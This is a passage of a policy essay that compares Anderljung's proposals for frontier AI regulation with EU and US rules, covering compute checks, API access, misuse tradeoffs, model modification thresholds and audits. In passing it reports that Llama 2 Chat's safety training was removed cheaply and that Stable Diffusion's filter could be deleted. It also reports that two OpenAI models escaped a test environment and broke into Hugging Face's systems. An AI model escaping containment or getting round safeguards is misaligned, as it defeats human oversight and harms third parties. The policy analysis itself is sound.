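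Governments could also require monitoring. In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) argues that this raises significant constitutional concerns in the US if it requires access to encrypted user data or makes companies build ways to decrypt it. Lu compares this to the long dispute over encryption "backdoors".

Even modest reporting carries risks. Sastry and colleagues point out that a regulator that collects details of every frontier training run becomes an attractive target for spies, and that its staff may later go to work for a competitor of the firms they oversaw. They recommend leaving out small-scale computing and limiting what regulators receive. Anderljung's licence check fits these limits well, since it needs little more than a provider's billing records. There is much less reason to make the provider read code, because the regulator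 can demand test results from the developer and send in outside auditors.

Checks by cloud providers will not find everything dangerous. AlphaFold 2 took less than 10^23 operations to train, a thousandth of the proposed threshold, and a harmful specialised model might need no more. Sastry and colleagues also describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Somebody has to control access to a finished model to limit what people do with it.

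### API access and open weights

Most of the duties that Anderljung wants developers to carry after release depend on API access. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) explains how API access would help. With only two authors, it is a better guide to Anderljung's own opinions than the papers with long author lists.

If the model behind the hospital's chatbot turns out to be good at designing toxins, and the hospital uses it through an API, the developer can add a filter for every customer at once. It can search its logs for customers who have already asked about toxins, close their accounts, and check the identity of anyone who wants fewer restrictions. It can refuse to fine-tune the model on chemical data. If none of that works, it can withdraw the model.

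If the model is open-weight, the developer can publish a safer version and a hospital can install it, but anyone who wants help making toxins will keep the old one. Safeguards that come with the weights are also easy to remove. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, users could turn off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

An API also lets a developer judge customers by what they do over time. Anderljung and Hazell suggest flagging users who repeatedly produce suspicious material, then investigating them or reducing their access. This partly addresses the phishing problem, where a developer can learn very little from a single request. They add that such methods work best when users don't know the details, as with speed cameras. A regulator would still need the details to check that the developer was using these methods.

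One of Anderljung and Hazell's cases shows both the benefits and the limits of API access. In 2021, two researchers reversed the setting that penalised toxic molecules in MegaSyn, a drug discovery system. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell propose offering such systems only through an API that blocks highly toxic results, with an approval process for scientists working on countermeasures. But the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so others could build a similar system. Anderljung and Hazell accept this but argue that reducing the number of people who can cause harm is still worthwhile.

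The hospital might reasonably prefer open weights anyway. If it runs the model on its own computers, patients' questions don't have to leave the building. If it uses an API, those questions pass through another company's servers, and that company may read or keep more of them the more closely it monitors for misuse.

### What restrictions cost legitimate users

Almost anything that hinders misuse also hinders use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They propose judging a restriction by multiplying two ratios. The "value ratio" compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from use:

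(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm ÷ average benefit)

The "targetedness ratio" measures how well the restriction picks out the misuses:

(share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (effect on each misuse ÷ effect on each use)

The product equals the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. If it is above one, the restriction does more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of running it.

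As a hypothetical example, suppose a model receives 100,000 biology questions, ten of them from people who mean harm. A filter blocks nine of those ten, but also 1% of the rest, which is about 1,000 questions from students and scientists. The filter is worth having only if the average misuse does at least 111 times as much harm as the average legitimate question does good. Serious help with a pandemic pathogen would easily meet that standard, but a tasteless picture probably wouldn't.

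Nobody knows these numbers, and the formula mostly helps show what would improve the result. Approving a vaccine laboratory in advance, for instance, reduces how many good questions the filter blocks. Filters in early 2023 were often clumsy. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Phishing is even harder to filter, because a fraudulent email can look just like a marketing email.

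Anderljung and Hazell warn that if developers restrict academics' access for fear of misuse, society loses some of its ability to examine powerful models. Such restrictions would also weaken Anderljung's own programme, which relies on outside experts to check developers' work.

For these reasons, Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to limit harm as it happens or punish it afterwards, when more facts are known. They think restrictions on AI capabilities are justified when those later measures aren't enough, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be well targeted. Designing pathogens is a strong candidate for such restrictions, unlike most of what people ask a chatbot.

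### Where model hosts fit

Many customers get a model from a host and may never deal directly with the developer. Williams and colleagues list model hosts among the actors in the supply chain but leave how to regulate them to further work.

Hosts differ greatly in what they can do. Amazon Bedrock runs models on Amazon's servers, so it can check customers, keep logs and cut people off, even when the model itself is open-weight. When it offers a closed model, the developer may need Amazon's help to identify the users. Hugging Face lets people download models. It can remove a dangerous model from its site, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

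In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they say similar measures could help if governments wanted to regulate those services. Any duty on hosts would probably work best against casual misuse, since a determined person can download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere.

### If training gets cheap

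Licences and cloud checks both depend on frontier training staying expensive and few companies doing it. So far, the most advanced models have become more expensive to train. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to early 2023, while the computing power available per dollar took two years or more to double.

Matching an *old* model gets cheaper, however. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years.

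Whether this makes the scheme unworkable depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a model is dangerous because it is ahead of everyone else's defences, regulators can keep watching the few leading companies. But if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide a non-expert through making a pathogen, the number of companies to watch will keep growing until regulators can't watch them all.

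The number of developers was already growing by 2024, when Bernardi and colleagues cited a count of 56 models from 29 organisations trained with more compute than GPT-3. Open-weight models weaken the assumption further. Cursor didn't have to pay to train the base model for Composer 2, and people who download Moonshot's Kimi K3 don't have to pay for its training either, though neither example shows that frontier training is cheap.

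*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi and colleagues with Anderljung as senior author, argues that as controls on models become less effective, overseeing ever smaller developers, perhaps eventually individuals, would be impractical and undesirable. It therefore recommends that society also invest in "adaptation", meaning measures that reduce the harm from an AI capability once it is available.

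Bernardi and colleagues divide these measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, if terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, avoidance would include international agreements to track and prosecute them. Defence would include using AI to find and fix the grid's weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Remedy would include backup power for hospitals and practised plans for restarting the grid. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim that any one of them is worth its cost.

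Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers support adaptation by testing models before deployment and releasing them in stages, which gives everyone else time to prepare. During that time, defenders could use the best models to repair software while attackers have only weaker ones. Adaptation might also make open weights safer to allow. Without it, Bernardi and colleagues say, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open models is to restrict openness.

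This works better for some threats than for others. A software company can release a fix in a day, although its customers may be slow to install it. Anderljung and Hazell think the damage from a chemical weapon would be hard to limit once somebody uses it. They want chemical synthesis companies to screen their orders, and they suspect that such controls matter more than anything done to the AI model. If dangerous models become cheap and common, more of the work will fall to chemical suppliers, grid operators and others who may have no part in building or selling AI.

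## How the view compares with EU and US rules

EU law comes closest to what Anderljung proposes. It places binding duties on the developers of the most capable models, and since August 2026 a regulator has had the power to fine them or take a model off the market. The US has no federal equivalent. A 2023 executive order required developers to report to the government, but President Trump revoked it. California has a disclosure law, and six companies have promised the White House that outsiders will audit their safety controls.

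### Who owes what under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the European market is the model's "provider". As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider has to write documentation for the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models can skip the documentation under certain conditions, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

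The law presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate other models. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are close to those in the 2023 paper, though the EU's threshold is ten times lower. Unlike the regime Anderljung favours, the law doesn't require a provider to get a licence before releasing a model.

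The medical software firm from the earlier example can use the developer's documentation to build its chatbot, and must design it so that patients know they are talking to an AI. The hospital has fewer duties. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that deployers must label deepfakes, disclose when AI wrote a published text on a matter of public interest, and warn people whose emotions an AI system is analysing. A shop that uses cameras to judge its customers' moods therefore needs a sign. The hospital's chatbot answers questions about rashes and does none of these things, so these duties don't apply to the hospital.

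The EU has postponed its heavier rules on high-risk uses until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This chatbot may fall into the second group if it counts as a medical device. From December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk systems will also have to assess how those systems affect people's fundamental rights (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). So in late 2026 the EU's rules fall mostly on developers, partly because of the delay.

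The Commission's guidelines have no separate section on cloud companies or model hosts. The Act does not set up a licensing system, so it has no counterpart to the licence check that Anderljung suggested for cloud companies.

### Broad principles first, detailed rules later

The EU AI Act states model providers' duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds specific measures for meeting them. For example, signatories agree to update a model's documentation as the model changes. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the law in some other way.

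Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code. But it is a collective text, so a passage that resembles one of his papers doesn't show that he wrote or agrees with that passage.

*From Principles to Rules*, a chapter he wrote with four others (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), is a better guide to his opinion on how detailed the law should be. It compares a principle, such as that frontier AI should be safe and secure, with a rule that prescribes a particular test for dangerous capabilities. Rules are clearer to companies and easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who isn't sure what companies ought to do.

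Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. They think the law should probably become more rule-based over time. They base this advice on the assumptions that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them but have incentives that don't match the public interest. They also assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate. Anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably want more rules from the start.

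The AI Act and the Code together roughly match this advice, but the advice depends heavily on oversight. If developers know the most but have the wrong incentives, a broad principle leaves them free to decide what it requires unless someone checks their compliance.

### How far the EU checks

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also restrict a model's availability and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel through which downstream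 firms can report a provider, so a medical software company that gets poor documentation can complain to the office.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Incident reporting seems suited to a detailed rule even now, because a regulator can set a deadline for reporting a break-in without understanding the model involved.

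Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers themselves declare, such as how much compute they used and how their models performed in tests. If they are right, the EU has adopted the principles that Schuett and colleagues wanted but does not yet have enough of the oversight.

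National authorities, which handle much of the enforcement against deployers, are further behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, though the deadline was August 2025.

### The one-third rule

A firm that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider too. The Act leaves open when this happens, so the Commission addressed it in the guidelines. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, the modification has to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change.

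For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 2 × 10^25. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung's illustrative marker was 10% of the threshold that brings a model into the regime. With the EU's threshold of 10^25, that gives 10^24, so the EU's marker is 20 times higher. Suppose a firm fine-tunes this model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP:

| Marker | FLOP | Is the firm above it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, if the firm knows or can estimate the original compute | 2 × 10^25 | No |
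| EU, if it can't | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Williams and colleagues' example | 10^24 | Yes |

The middle row comes from a fallback that the law firm Freshfields describes. A modifier that can't work out the original compute of a systemic-risk model uses a third of 10^25 as the threshold instead. Oddly, this means a modifier could escape a provider's duties for the same work if the original developer published the compute figure.

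The EU's marker is a reasonable test of whether somebody has in effect made a new model, but a worse test of whether they have made a dangerous model more dangerous, because it rises with the compute used to train the original. A firm could add almost 2 × 10^26 FLOP to a model trained with 6 × 10^26 and stay below the marker, while a company training a model from scratch would reach the systemic-risk threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of that amount.

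Williams and colleagues offered 10^24 only as an example, within a wider test that also covers firms that knowingly weaken a model's safeguards, however little compute they use. The EU rules may well not cover those firms. Orrick notes that compute isn't the only possible sign of a significant change, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

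In one respect the EU's rule is broader than the paper's test, which exempts anyone who modifies an unregulated model. Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as went into the base model, which is about nine times the EU's marker. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it would probably count as a provider even if the base model posed no systemic risk.

A firm above the marker has a provider's duties for its modification, plus the systemic-risk duties if the original was a systemic-risk model. Below the marker, neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for the changes. Orrick infers that the original provider usually is, unless the modifier sells the result under its own name. But the modifier has no legal duty to tell the provider what it changed, so Orrick advises providers to write reporting duties, audit rights and limits on fine-tuning into their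 contracts. This resembles the upstream approach that Williams and colleagues described, with private lawyers doing part of the regulator's work. The approach works less well for open-source models, because a model whose licence has too many restrictions loses the Act's open-source exemption.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the federal government what they were training or planned to train, how they would protect the model from theft, and what their red-teamers had found. The threshold was lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained on biological sequence data. The EU's rules on general-purpose models have no lower threshold for biological models, and they usually don't cover a model that can do only one narrow task, however much compute was used to train it.

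The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. This was the closest any of these regimes came to the cloud checks Anderljung suggested.

Anderljung supported the order's reporting duties. In a January 2024 article for the website Lawfare, he and the economist Anton Korinek called the order an important first step that would give the government much-needed insight. But they also wrote that "these requirements won't be enough". It wasn't clear what, if anything, the government could have done if the Commerce Department had learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

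They wanted a new federal regulator, perhaps inside the Commerce Department, that could enforce standards and license releases. For the riskiest systems, a company might have to make the case that its model is safe, rather than the regulator having to prove it unsafe, because the company knows far more. Governments would subsidise smaller firms and use antitrust law to keep the costs from entrenching the largest ones.

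Anderljung and Korinek wanted rules for users and deployers as well as developers. They compared AI to aviation, where a regulator approves each new aeroplane and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers. They also praised the US executive order's plan for DNA synthesis companies to screen customers' orders for dangerous pathogens.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Its reporting duties ended with it because they rested on presidential authority and no statute required them. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

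### California's law and the White House accord

California's SB 53, a statute passed in 2025, covers developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It therefore combines a compute threshold with something like the company-based trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer. These companies must publish a framework for managing severe risks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices, making them disclose the evidence and letting government bodies verify it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar rules.

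This resembles the advice in *From Principles to Rules*, and the disclosure duties resemble what Anderljung and Korinek wanted as a first building block. These similarities don't show that Anderljung backed or influenced SB 53. Two of his GovAI colleagues helped write the Carnegie report, but he isn't an author. SB 53 also doesn't give California the power he and Korinek found missing in 2024, since developers can release a model without the state's approval.

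At the federal level, companies have made promises instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three.

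The signatories of the voluntary White House AI safety accord declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Anderljung wants the law to enforce that responsibility. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord does not address Anderljung's objection to relying on self-regulation.

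| | Developers | Cloud companies and hosts | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation; for systemic-risk models, also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No separate duties for hosting a model | Some notices and labels now; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Reports on models above 10^26 FLOP | Planned reports on foreign customers | No comparable reports |
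| SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports | None | None |
| 2026 accord (voluntary) | Controls, audits, board oversight | None | None |

Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud services, did not sign the accord. Google signed, but its promises cover the models it trains and deploys and don't require it to check who rents its chips.

Courts may fill some of the gap. Anderljung's 2024 article on tort law gave them a supplementary role, though he and Korinek thought new legislation would probably be needed to hold companies liable for reckless releases. OpenAI now faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs rely on a computer fraud statute and argue that the models' autonomy doesn't excuse OpenAI from liability. The models broke in during testing, so a rule that applied only once a customer used them would have taken effect too late.

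### Who checks the developers

Anderljung's more recent work deals with whether people can trust what developers report. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he co-wrote, is about what GovAI's summary calls "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' claims about safety and security. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, also on his list of publications, covers outsiders who find flaws in general-purpose AI and describes the means of reporting them as seriously underdeveloped.

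SB 53 provides for only part of this. It gives the state a role in verifying claims but doesn't require developers to hire an independent auditor. The Carnegie report concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The report also recommends that the state make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

Under the accord, companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies' minimum internal standards aren't due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before there are standards to check against, and no date is set for finishing. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board. Anderljung and Korinek wanted outside assessments to inform a regulator's decision about whether a model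 could be released, but under the accord the company still makes that decision.
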